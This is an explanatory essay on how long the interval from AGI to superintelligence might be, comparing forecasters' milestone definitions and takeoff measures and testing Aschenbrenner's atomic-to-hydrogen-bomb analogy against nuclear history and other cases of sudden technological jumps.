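# From the first transformative AI to superintelligence: how long the interval may be and why it matters

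## The two steps and how the time between them is measured

People who forecast AI development often divide it into two steps. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as people can. The second is superintelligence, which is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. Forecasters call the passage from AGI to superintelligence "takeoff", and they disagree about whether it will take days, years or decades. Some also argue that the step to superintelligence will matter as much as the arrival of AGI.

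Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is the best-known recent advocate of the second step's importance. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the second chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he likens AGI to the atomic bomb and superintelligence to the hydrogen bomb. He writes that going from the one bomb to the other was "arguably just as important" as inventing the first. He expects the same of the move from AGI to superintelligence, which he thinks might take less than a year. He has a financial interest in the subject, since he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

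Aschenbrenner's claim combines three quantities that can vary separately. The first is the calendar time, which he puts at under a year. The second is the size of the gap in ability, which he puts at five or more factors of ten in "effective compute", a unit that counts both computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms running on it. He compares this gap to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2023. The third is the delay before the new ability changes anything outside the laboratory, which he expects to be longer, with the leaps in other sciences coming over years. A large gap could also take longer than a year to cross, and Aschenbrenner himself remarks that the jump would be wild enough if it took another four or eight years at the present pace.

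The underlying idea dates back to 1965, when the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument is plausible as far as it goes, but it doesn't specify a speed. A machine that needs twenty years to design its successor fits Good's premises as well as one that needs a week. People also tend to forget that Good starts with a machine already far above human level, which is roughly what people now mean by superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's argument requires only AI that can do the job of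 an AI researcher, which means reading the literature, coming up with questions, running experiments and interpreting the results. This lower starting point turns Good's argument into a claim about what happens soon after AGI.

### Names for the milestones

Forecasters also use the term "transformative AI" for AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, so it could come before AGI if weaker systems spread widely enough, or well after AGI if companies were slow to put AGI to use.

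AGI has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, requires AGI to do roughly 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, though he allows that many narrow systems working together might meet this standard. Such differences in wording change forecasts a great deal. The RAND report cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

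The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has mostly stopped using the word. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses a sequence of narrower milestones. It separates coding skill from "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. The table gives the main milestones with the tests from that model. The wording for the Automated Coder follows the group's August 2026 update.

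| Milestone | Meaning | Working test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Using 5% of the company's computing power, AI alone is as productive at coding as human coders with no AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that can fully automate AI research and development, making all human researchers obsolete | Passes the AC test and, using 1% of the company's computing power, has research taste as good as if every human researcher there matched the top one |
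| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI that could automate all white-collar work at the level of top experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of today's remote jobs in the United States |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | Could do the same 95% of jobs, with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional |

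The "twice as large" in the bottom row has a definite meaning. The AI Futures Project places an AI on the bell curve of human ability and measures its distance from the median in standard deviations. The condition is then:

ASI's score − best human's score = 2 × (best human's score − median professional's score)

If the best human in some field is 3 standard deviations above the median, ASI must be 9 above it. On a normal distribution, about one person in nine billion billion would be that good, so the group suggests imagining a sample drawn from parallel Earths. The definition is exact, but nobody could directly check whether an AI meets it.

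The definitions of the milestones have also changed over time. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, an earlier publication from the AI Futures Project, a SAR had to do the best human researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The project later dropped the requirement that it work 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers. An easier SAR milestone is reached sooner, so the forecast time from SAR to ASI gets longer even if nobody has changed their mind about the technology. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that when the group does plot a date for "AGI", it means TED-AI. TED-AI is much harder to achieve than RAND's "most economically valuable work", so a forecaster who defines AGI this way will tend to report a shorter time between AGI and superintelligence.

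### Competing measures of takeoff

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group, lists his three speeds as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). By this standard even Aschenbrenner's "less than one year" would probably count as moderate, though most people discussing it today would call it very fast. Other forecasters start measuring from less advanced AI. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counts takeoff from SAR to ASI and treats everything before SAR as a separate question of timelines. The AI Futures Project often reports the time from AC to ASI.

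Davidson thinks the more important disagreement is about an earlier period, when AI is still below human level but already has a huge effect on the economy. He therefore measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary workflow changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. "Automate" means that there is enough computing power to run AI in place of every person doing the task, which is a stronger condition than having one system that can do it.

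Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. He thinks 5% would be too low, because a single success such as automated driving might reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. World output is around $100 trillion a year and about half of that pays for human labour, so automating 20% of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

His method also shows how the size of a gap relates to the time it takes to cross. He estimates how much more effective compute developers need to train AGI than to train the 20% system, and then divides by the speed at which effective compute grows:

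takeoff time ≈ gap in effective compute ÷ average speed of growth

Davidson's best guess for the gap is four factors of ten, though he finds anything from one to eight plausible. At half a factor of ten per year, crossing a four-factor gap takes eight years. It takes less time if AI systems help with the research, and his median for the whole passage is about three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski. Progress can be both smooth and fast, which the older habit of calling any smooth path a "slow takeoff" obscured.

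Davidson's interval ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so the two barely overlap. A forecaster can consistently expect a long passage from 20% to 100% followed by a very short one from AGI to superintelligence, and Davidson himself puts the later passage at less than a year.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measures takeoff by economic growth. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he calls takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in the history of the world economy. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of AGI is easier to build than AGI, so somebody will build it first, and it would already bring nearly as much growth and military power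 as AGI.

Christiano's test has a yes-or-no answer and doesn't measure the interval in years. Its advantage is that it uses figures governments already publish. Its weakness, which Davidson raises against growth measures in general, is that AI's abilities could grow explosively while output barely rose, or rose only much later, because of bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy.

### One history, several intervals

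The dates and figures in this example are invented for easy arithmetic and are not a forecast. In January 2028, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. An Automated Coder arrives in July 2029 and a Superhuman AI Researcher in January 2031. In January 2033, AI can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and there are enough chips to run it everywhere. TED-AI follows in April 2033 and ASI in October 2033. Because businesses and regulators are cautious, world output grows by only 4% a year through 2033, then by 15% in 2034, 40% in 2035 and 110% in 2036.

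| Measure | Start | End | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | January 2028 | January 2033 | 5 years |
| AI Futures Project: AC to ASI | July 2029 | October 2033 | 4 years 3 months |
| METR: SAR to ASI | January 2031 | October 2033 | 2 years 9 months |
| Bostrom: human-level AI to superintelligence | January 2033 | October 2033 | 9 months (moderate) |
| TED-AI to ASI | April 2033 | October 2033 | 6 months |
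| Christiano: four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | – | – | No, so takeoff is fast |

The intervals run from six months to five years, even though everybody agrees on every date. People can therefore use the same dates to argue that governments will have plenty of warning or almost none.

Christiano's test, unlike the other measures, depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. Output first doubles within a single year in 2036, more than two years after superintelligence arrives. Over the previous four years, from the start of 2032 to the end of 2035, it grows by about 74%, which is less than a doubling, so the test classifies the takeoff as fast. If AI developed on the same dates but businesses adopted it faster, so that output grew by 20% a year from the start of 2029, output would more than double by the start of 2033, before any single year of doubling. The test would then classify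 the takeoff as slow.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from this sort of mismatch, with some people forecasting technical capability and others forecasting deployment or the transformation of society. They don't think it explains all of the disagreement, because people who share definitions, training and even an employer still reach very different conclusions.

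### Uneven capability

Real AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, though this discussion has so far treated ability as a single quantity that rises past human level. In 2024, Aschenbrenner called GPT-4 "somewhat uneven" because it did much better than bright high-school students on some tasks and could not do others at all. He attributed most of the weaknesses to fixable problems in how people set the models up. That may be right, but people may not fix them all at once, and the order in which they do affects when the interval starts and ends.

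In the same invented history, AI matches professional mathematicians in January 2026 and far surpasses the best of them in January 2028. It doesn't match people at some kinds of office work, such as looking after a client's affairs for months, until January 2033, and it becomes superhuman at them in October 2033. In mathematics, AI takes two years to go from human level to far above it, and gets there five years before AGI. But the official interval from AGI to superintelligence is nine months, because office work alone determines it.

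Both definitions require "nearly all" skills, so AGI arrives only when the last important skill reaches human level, and superintelligence only when the last important skill goes far beyond it. If one skill lags and delays the AGI date, AI may be superhuman at nearly everything else by the time that skill reaches human level, and the measured interval shrinks to however long that skill takes to go far beyond it. A system might by then have spent years producing mathematics that no person could produce, without counting as AGI. If a forecaster instead adopts a looser definition, such as most economically valuable work, the start date comes years earlier and the interval grows. A lagging skill can also delay the end date. An AI that can do all AI research far better than people, and so can improve itself, may still not count as superintelligence because it is mediocre at some unrelated job.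 The 95% threshold in the tests for TED-AI and ASI reduces this problem a little, since an AI can pass while still failing at a few jobs.

Davidson partly deals with the problem by measuring the interval separately for two sets of tasks. In his simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% is 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The interval for the economy is shorter because the simulations give weight to the possibility that research is much easier to automate. If it is, AI is already doing most research by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks, so progress is already quick when the economy's interval begins.

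The AI Futures Project's finer sequence of milestones has the same problem, since it puts full automation of coding before superhuman research taste. The project's August 2026 update reports results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. In the same update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI makes software engineers about twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of about twenty times. The P-Zero results are preliminary and checkable tasks are probably the easier kind, so this is weak evidence that the milestones are in the wrong order. It does suggest that AI could be most of the way to a later milestone while still some distance from an earlier one.

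There may also be no particular day on which a milestone arrives. A reader commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked how anyone would know that the Automated Coder had arrived, given that there might never be a clear moment when companies would rather lay off their engineers than give up AI. The milestone is defined by that choice, which no company is likely to face in practice. The same reader wondered whether AI might speed up development tenfold or a hundredfold while companies still needed engineers for some skill it lacked. In that case, much of the acceleration that people associate with takeoff would happen before its official start.

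## The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner opens his chapter on the intelligence explosion with a short history of bombing. In the air raids on Tokyo, hundreds of bombers dropped thousands of tons of conventional bombs. Later in 1945, one atomic bomb did similar damage to Hiroshima, and seven years after that, the hydrogen bomb multiplied the explosive yield by a thousand again. He sees the atomic bomb as a more efficient bombing campaign and the hydrogen bomb as a device for annihilating whole countries. Similarly, he expects AGI to be a more efficient version of what people already have, and superintelligence to be much more alien.

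The first five nuclear powers all built both weapons, so there is a fair amount of history to compare with this account.

### The time between the two bombs

Atomic bombs get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Hydrogen bombs, or thermonuclear bombs, get much of theirs from fusion, the joining of light atoms. In the two-stage design that all five countries eventually adopted, a fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage. The table compares each country's first fission test with its first successful two-stage test. Yields are in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions of tons), and the last three columns are in years.

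| Country | First fission test | First successful two-stage test | Interval | Lag behind the US, fission | Lag behind the US, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945, 21 kilotons | 1 November 1952, 10.4 megatons | 7.3 | – | – |
| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949, 22 kilotons | 22 November 1955, 1.6 megatons | 6.2 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952, 25 kilotons | 8 November 1957, 1.8 megatons | 5.1 | 7.2 | 5.0 |
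| France | 13 February 1960, 70 kilotons | 24 August 1968, 2.6 megatons | 8.5 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| China | 16 October 1964, 22 kilotons | 17 June 1967, 3.3 megatons | 2.7 | 19.3 | 14.6 |

The 21-kiloton figure for the first American test comes from Atomic Archive's *United States' Nuclear Tests*, though some later estimates are nearer 25. Britain also exploded a two-stage device in May 1957, but it yielded only about 300 kilotons. Counting that test instead would cut the British interval to 4.6 years.

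Aschenbrenner's "7 years" is right for the United States. The average for the five countries is about six years, and even the shortest interval, 2.7 years, is well above the "less than one year" he expects between AGI and superintelligence. The history may support his view of how much the second step matters, but not of how fast it will come, which he bases on a different argument, about AI doing AI research.

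China's short interval is also a little misleading. Chinese scientists began thermonuclear research in 1961, three years before their country tested its first atomic bomb, so the 2.7 years between its two tests understates the time the second step took. China also knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, since three other countries had already built one. Knowing this must help, but it doesn't guarantee a short interval, because France knew it too and took longer than the United States. A lead at the first step doesn't guarantee a lead at the second either, since China tested an atomic bomb more than four and a half years after France but a hydrogen bomb fourteen months before it.

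The Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States in building an atomic bomb and about three years behind in building a hydrogen bomb. Herbert York, a physicist who ran one of America's two nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1950s, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most American atomic scientists had estimated at the end of the war that the Soviets would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. They took four years and six weeks. York recalls that nearly everyone in Washington was still astonished, because they had forgotten the estimate or had never heard it, and because they thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward. Spies had also helped the Soviet programme. A history from the University of Pittsburgh describes Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, as by far its most valuable source of atomic information.

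The length of the second lag depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. York dates the first Soviet two-stage test to 23 November 1955, and Atomic Archive's *Joe 6/RDS-37* dates it to the day before. But on 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a 400-kiloton bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. If that counts as a hydrogen bomb, the Soviets were only nine months behind the United States, and their interval between the atomic and hydrogen bombs was four years. York says it wasn't a real "superbomb", because a large fission explosion was burning a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and the design couldn't be scaled up indefinitely. The definition of the milestone can therefore change the interval by more than two years, even for bombs, where everyone can measure the explosion.

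### What filled the American interval

American scientists had been working on the theory of a fusion bomb, which they called the "Super", since about 1942. The work never had a high priority, and by 1949 it had produced nothing practical. That year, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The American military quickly detected the fallout, as Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* recounts, and the government began looking for a response.

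The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build the Super for years. His allies now included the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez; Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy; and Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. They argued that the Soviets would eventually build a hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did. They thought holding back would at best mean choosing to become a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They also saw no moral difference between developing this weapon and any other.

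The Commission put the question to its scientific advisers, a committee of nine chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs. Eight of them met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and none would endorse a high-priority programme. In its report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) gave both technical and moral reasons. It said that only exploding a bomb would show whether its design worked, and that it might take many such tests to find a workable design or show that none existed. The members were also unsure whether the Super would be cheaper than fission bombs per square mile destroyed. They still thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of success within five years.

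Some of Oppenheimer's critics later accused him of understating the technical prospects to strengthen the moral case. York thinks this last forecast refutes them, because what was known in 1949 didn't justify a much more positive one. If anything, the committee was too pessimistic. The United States needed three years and the Soviets needed six, though the majority had thought the Soviets might not succeed within a decade.

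The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon. Six, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that American restraint would set an example of limiting war. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country couldn't make much progress without a test, which other countries would probably detect.

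In the same report, the committee still recommended more effort on atomic bombs for the battlefield and supported research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient. The six also argued that America could retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super.

The committee reconsidered the question in December, and no member changed his mind. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Commission, agreed with them. President Truman disagreed and ordered the work to go ahead on 31 January 1950.

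The programme then ran into trouble because the design was bad. During 1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleagues showed that the version of the Super which Teller had been promoting needed far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than planned and would probably fail even then. The United States had a crash programme but no workable idea until early 1951, when Ulam and Teller found a new arrangement in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size. York says that they thought of it during the last calculations for a test called George, which other scientists were preparing in order to show that fusion could happen in an experimental device at all. The first full test of the new idea, Ivy Mike, followed on 1 November 1952.

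Mike was not a usable weapon because its fuel, a form of hydrogen called liquid deuterium, had to stay extremely cold. Sixteen months later, in March 1954, the Bravo test used a more practical fuel in a device that engineers could readily adapt for aircraft.

The seven years and three and a half months divide roughly into three periods. For the first four and a half years, before Truman's decision, a few people worked on the theory at low priority. Scientists then spent a little over a year discovering that the old design wouldn't work and finding a better one. Turning that design into an explosion took about another twenty months. The country was therefore not trying very hard for more than 60% of the interval. Even so, a determined government starting in 1945 might still have needed more than three years. York points out that electronic computers improved enormously in the early 1950s,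 and an earlier programme would have had to do without those improvements.

The nuclear interval is therefore a poor guide to how long a second step takes when people want it badly from the start. AI companies already say they are aiming for superintelligence, so they are unlikely to build AGI and then leave the next step to a handful of theorists for four years. But the year of failure shows that money and urgency don't help much if the central idea is missing.

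### How much bigger the second bomb was

Aschenbrenner's thousandfold increase is roughly right for energy, but destruction grows more slowly than energy. Mike yielded 10.4 megatons, about 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb's 15 kilotons, and Bravo yielded 15 megatons, 1,000 times as much.

The reason is geometry. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of the radius, so to double the distance at which the blast can knock down a building, a bomb needs eight times the energy. The area it destroys depends on the square of the radius. This gives two simple rules:

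ratio of radii = (ratio of yields)^(1/3)

ratio of areas = (ratio of yields)^(2/3)

Mike's yield was about 693 times that of the Hiroshima bomb (10,400 kilotons against 15). Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so Mike's blast reached about nine times as far (∛693 ≈ 8.85) and covered about 78 times the area (8.85² ≈ 78).

The General Advisory Committee's figures follow the same pattern. The majority described a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb and 20 to 100 times the area of damage. For those energies, the rule gives 22 to 100 times the area. The next table applies the rule to the other large bombs of the period.

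| Bomb | Yield | Energy compared with Hiroshima | Blast radius | Blast area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test, August 1953 (partly fusion) | 400 kilotons | 27 times | 3.0 times | 9 times |
| Ivy King, November 1952 (fission only) | 500 kilotons | 33 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Soviet two-stage test, November 1955 | 1.6 megatons | 107 times | 4.7 times | 22 times |
| Ivy Mike, November 1952 | 10.4 megatons | 693 times | 8.9 times | 78 times |
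| Castle Bravo, March 1954 | 15 megatons | 1,000 times | 10 times | 100 times |

It would take 78 Hiroshima bombs to destroy as large an area as one Mike, and their combined yield would be about 1.2 megatons, or 11% of Mike's. Big bombs waste most of their energy on pulverising things near the centre that a smaller bomb would have destroyed. For the same reason, many small bombs scattered over many cities would destroy far more than one explosion with the same total energy. This qualifies Aschenbrenner's remark that a single hydrogen bomb had more explosive power than all the bombs of the Second World War combined.

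The rule only covers blast. As bombs get larger, the reach of their burning heat grows faster than the reach of their blast, and radioactive fallout can drift far beyond both. The committee correctly expected "very grave contamination problems". Fallout from Bravo sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, all of them far from the blast. So 78 is too low for the total harm that Mike could have done over a populated country, though nobody can give a single correct number.

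Aschenbrenner's five or more factors of ten in effective compute measure an input, as a bomb's yield does, rather than its effect. Physicists know the exponent that converts yield into area destroyed, so they can calculate that a bomb with 700 times the yield destroys about 78 times the area. Nobody knows the corresponding exponent for AI. A hundred-thousandfold increase in effective compute might make AI a little better at running a company or winning a war, or incomparably better.

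### Which bomb mattered more

Before 1952, destroying a large country took a fleet of bombers and many atomic bombs, but afterwards a few aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs could do most of it. In a 1949 memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the members of the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that one hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, could obliterate 100 or more square miles. The advisory committee thought that only the means of delivery limited the bomb's size, and that using a ship or submarine would remove even that limit. Six of its members wrote that the Super was "in a totally different category" from an atomic bomb.

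Winston Churchill also thought that the atomic bomb, for all its terrors, had left events within human control. But after the hydrogen bomb, he told Parliament in 1955, "the entire foundation of human affairs was revolutionized" (quoted in an essay in The New York Review of Books).

Aschenbrenner also argues, in a footnote in *Situational Awareness*, that much of what was perverse about the Cold War came from military planners replacing atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs without changing their policies or war plans. He credits this point to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner. It's a good point, and it doesn't depend on the exact size of the jump. If people plan for the first technology and the second arrives before they revise those plans, they'll use the second under rules that are badly suited to it.

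The case on the other side is that the United States already had atomic bombs, and a country that can drop hundreds of them can destroy another country's cities with or without hydrogen bombs. This is why the committee was confident that the American stockpile could answer a Soviet Super. Fission bombs were also getting more powerful, and two weeks after Mike, the United States tested Ivy King, a 500-kiloton fission bomb. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos during the war, had first proposed it as a substitute for the Super, but by the time of the test it had become a backup. King could devastate about ten times as much area as the Hiroshima bomb, and eight Kings could cover about as much as one Mike. The first Soviet two-stage bomb could cover only about twice as much as one King, and most cities aren't large enough for the difference to matter much to the people living in them.

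York used these facts to argue, in his article and in his book *The Advisors* (1976), that the United States could safely have waited. In the book's preface, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's blog post *The Advisors* (2011), he complains that American policies drove the arms race "at a substantially faster pace than was really necessary" for the country's own security.

York supposes that Truman takes the committee's advice in 1950, that the Soviets ignore this restraint, and that the United States keeps improving its fission bombs. In August 1953 the Soviets test their partly thermonuclear bomb, as they did in reality. By then the United States has the 500-kiloton King, so the Soviets have only caught up. But the test alarms the Americans, who start a crash programme with better computers, more theory and more experimental data than they had in 1950. He thinks the Americans would have tested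 something like Mike between September 1955 and April 1956.

The outcome depends on how soon the Soviets find the two-stage idea. In what York calls the worst plausible world, they test their superbomb in November 1955, as they did in reality, within a few months of the Americans. York thinks such a small gap would not have mattered, because going from a successful prototype to many deployed weapons usually takes several years, and the United States had more factories. In the world he considers most probable, the Soviets develop the superbomb in 1957 or 1958, well after the Americans, because without the Mike test they have no proof that a much bigger bomb is possible and no fallout to analyse.

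York's numbers are hard to fault, but he was writing in the 1970s with knowledge that nobody in Washington had in 1950. Truman couldn't have known that the Soviets' first attempt would be a 400-kiloton bomb of limited design. York's worst case also leaves the Soviet date unchanged, and it is easy to imagine a worse case. The advocates of the Super were right that the Soviets would build it anyway, since York himself reports that both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time. His argument shows that waiting would probably have turned out fine, but it doesn't quite show that waiting was safe.

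York thought waiting might also have led to an agreement never to build hydrogen bombs, perhaps once Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, though he put the chance at much less than even. According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative to building them, and the two may have missed a great opportunity for arms control.

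The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949 and on two-stage bombs from November 1952 to November 1955, but it did not dominate the world in either period. This suggests that being first to take the second step did not decide who came out on top. During the first monopoly, a Communist coup brought Czechoslovakia under Moscow's control, the Soviets blockaded Berlin, and the Chinese Communists captured Peking. Part of the explanation is that the United States had very few bombs at the start. The government later counted nine in 1946 and fifty in 1948. The United States was also unwilling to use them to get its way, and in 1946 its Baruch Plan proposed giving an international body control over all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, in part because the Soviets saw it as a way of making American superiority permanent.

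With both the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, a lead of three or four years in the most powerful weapon ever built gave the United States much less than people might have predicted. This counts equally against the idea that either bomb settled the contest between the two countries. The monopoly may still have stopped Stalin from doing something worse, and many Americans at the time thought the bomb made up for the larger Communist armies.

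Aschenbrenner's phrase "arguably just as important" seems fair for the hydrogen bomb's destructive power but too strong for its effect on the balance of power, at least in the first few years. The atomic bomb had already allowed one aircraft to destroy a city, and a large fission arsenal would have made war between the superpowers close to suicidal.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference is that AGI could take over the research that leads to superintelligence, whereas atomic bombs couldn't design the hydrogen bomb. Atomic bombs were part of the hydrogen bomb, and testing them produced useful data, but human physicists still had to think of the new design, and having atomic bombs didn't make them think any faster. Aschenbrenner's forecast of less than a year depends entirely on AGI taking over the research. If he's right, the five intervals in the table are almost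 no guide to AI. If AI turns out to speed up research only slightly, they become more relevant, since people would then take the second step much as they did before.

Aschenbrenner ends the chapter with a nuclear comparison that fits better. A nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes others to split, feeds on itself as an intelligence explosion would. He recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and couldn't convince anyone. Even after the discovery of fission in 1938, he adds, Fermi, Niels Bohr and most other scientists thought it prudent to play down the possibility of a bomb. The story is true, and it's a reasonable warning against dismissing an idea because it sounds crazy. But it's weak evidence that the idea of an intelligence explosion is correct, because people remember Szilard but not most of the others whose alarming theories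 went nowhere.

Some smaller differences also matter. York claimed that a few months' lead meant nothing because bombs took years to manufacture in quantity, but a company can copy a trained AI system onto its existing chips almost immediately. The General Advisory Committee could recommend giving up the Super at no economic cost because the weapon had "no known or foreseen nonmilitary applications". Superintelligence would have a great many, so giving it up would be far harder. And Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have relied on instruments to detect a test, whereas a company could train a superintelligent system without releasing anything into the air that its rivals could detect.

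Other writers reject comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons more generally, mostly with regulation in mind. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, complain that treating AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons distorts the discussion of how to regulate it. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the differences matter more than the similarities, because dozens of firms in many countries are developing AI, which makes its spread much harder to limit. The article recommends focusing on norms of responsible behaviour and learning from efforts to control cyberweapons, biological weapons and activity in space.

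AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* raises a related objection, that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep out of most people's hands. The nearest equivalent is computing power, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips, which weakens the objection. But chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than uranium, and controlling the chips that trained a model doesn't help much once somebody has published it.

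*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, makes a criticism that applies more directly to Aschenbrenner. It calls the comparison with the sudden destruction of a nuclear war "a misleadingly simple analogy" and suggests a better one is nuclear winter, a disruption that spreads through many connected systems in ways that are hard to foresee. If AI changes the world like that, there may be no single event like the Mike test that marks the arrival of superintelligence, because AI could become superhuman at one task after another over many years.

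The most thorough defence of nuclear comparisons is Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz accepts most of the differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful. It gives people a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry and deterrence, makes ambitious proposals such as international control easier to discuss, and provides warnings. One warning comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even wartime security wouldn't stop the key ideas of AI from leaking. He therefore thinks it would be a mistake to put off safety research until just before powerful AI arrives and count on secrecy to keep rivals far enough behind to leave time for it.

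That seems right as a defence of studying nuclear history, but Aschenbrenner uses the analogy to suggest what will happen, and for that the similarities do have to be close. Historians are wary of this sort of use. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* concludes that history offers lessons but not blueprints. Hatz also reports a warning from Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, two of the researchers in the review, that nuclear history is a sample of one. The table of five countries doesn't really solve this problem, because four of them followed a country that had already shown that both bombs would work.

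## Other precedents: games, mathematics and sudden jumps in technology

Bombs are only one technology, and the histories of others support a range of conclusions. AI Impacts has compiled the most systematic collection of cases in which a technology jumped ahead of its earlier trend. It has also measured how long computers took to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human at various games.

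### Sudden jumps in technology

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a discontinuity means abrupt progress far above what people would have expected by extending the past trend. The group measures its size by how many years early the progress came. For a trend that rises in a straight line, this is:

size of jump in years = (new record − value the trend predicted) ÷ yearly gain on the trend

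Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a good example of sudden progress. For decades, the highest temperature at which any of them worked rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Then in 1987 researchers found one that worked at over 90 kelvin. AI Impacts counts this as 140 years of progress at once, or about 57 kelvin at the old rate. It calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a longer one "large", and it calls a jump "robust" if it clearly departs from the past trend.

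*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. Grace and her colleagues found ten events that caused such jumps, including the pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons.

That percentage is almost certainly too high for technology in general, because the researchers began with about ninety suggested discontinuities and mostly investigated the ones that looked likely (AI Impacts, 2019). AI Impacts (2015) describes the result as at best a "loose upper bound". A separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that only a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would make the rate 8%.

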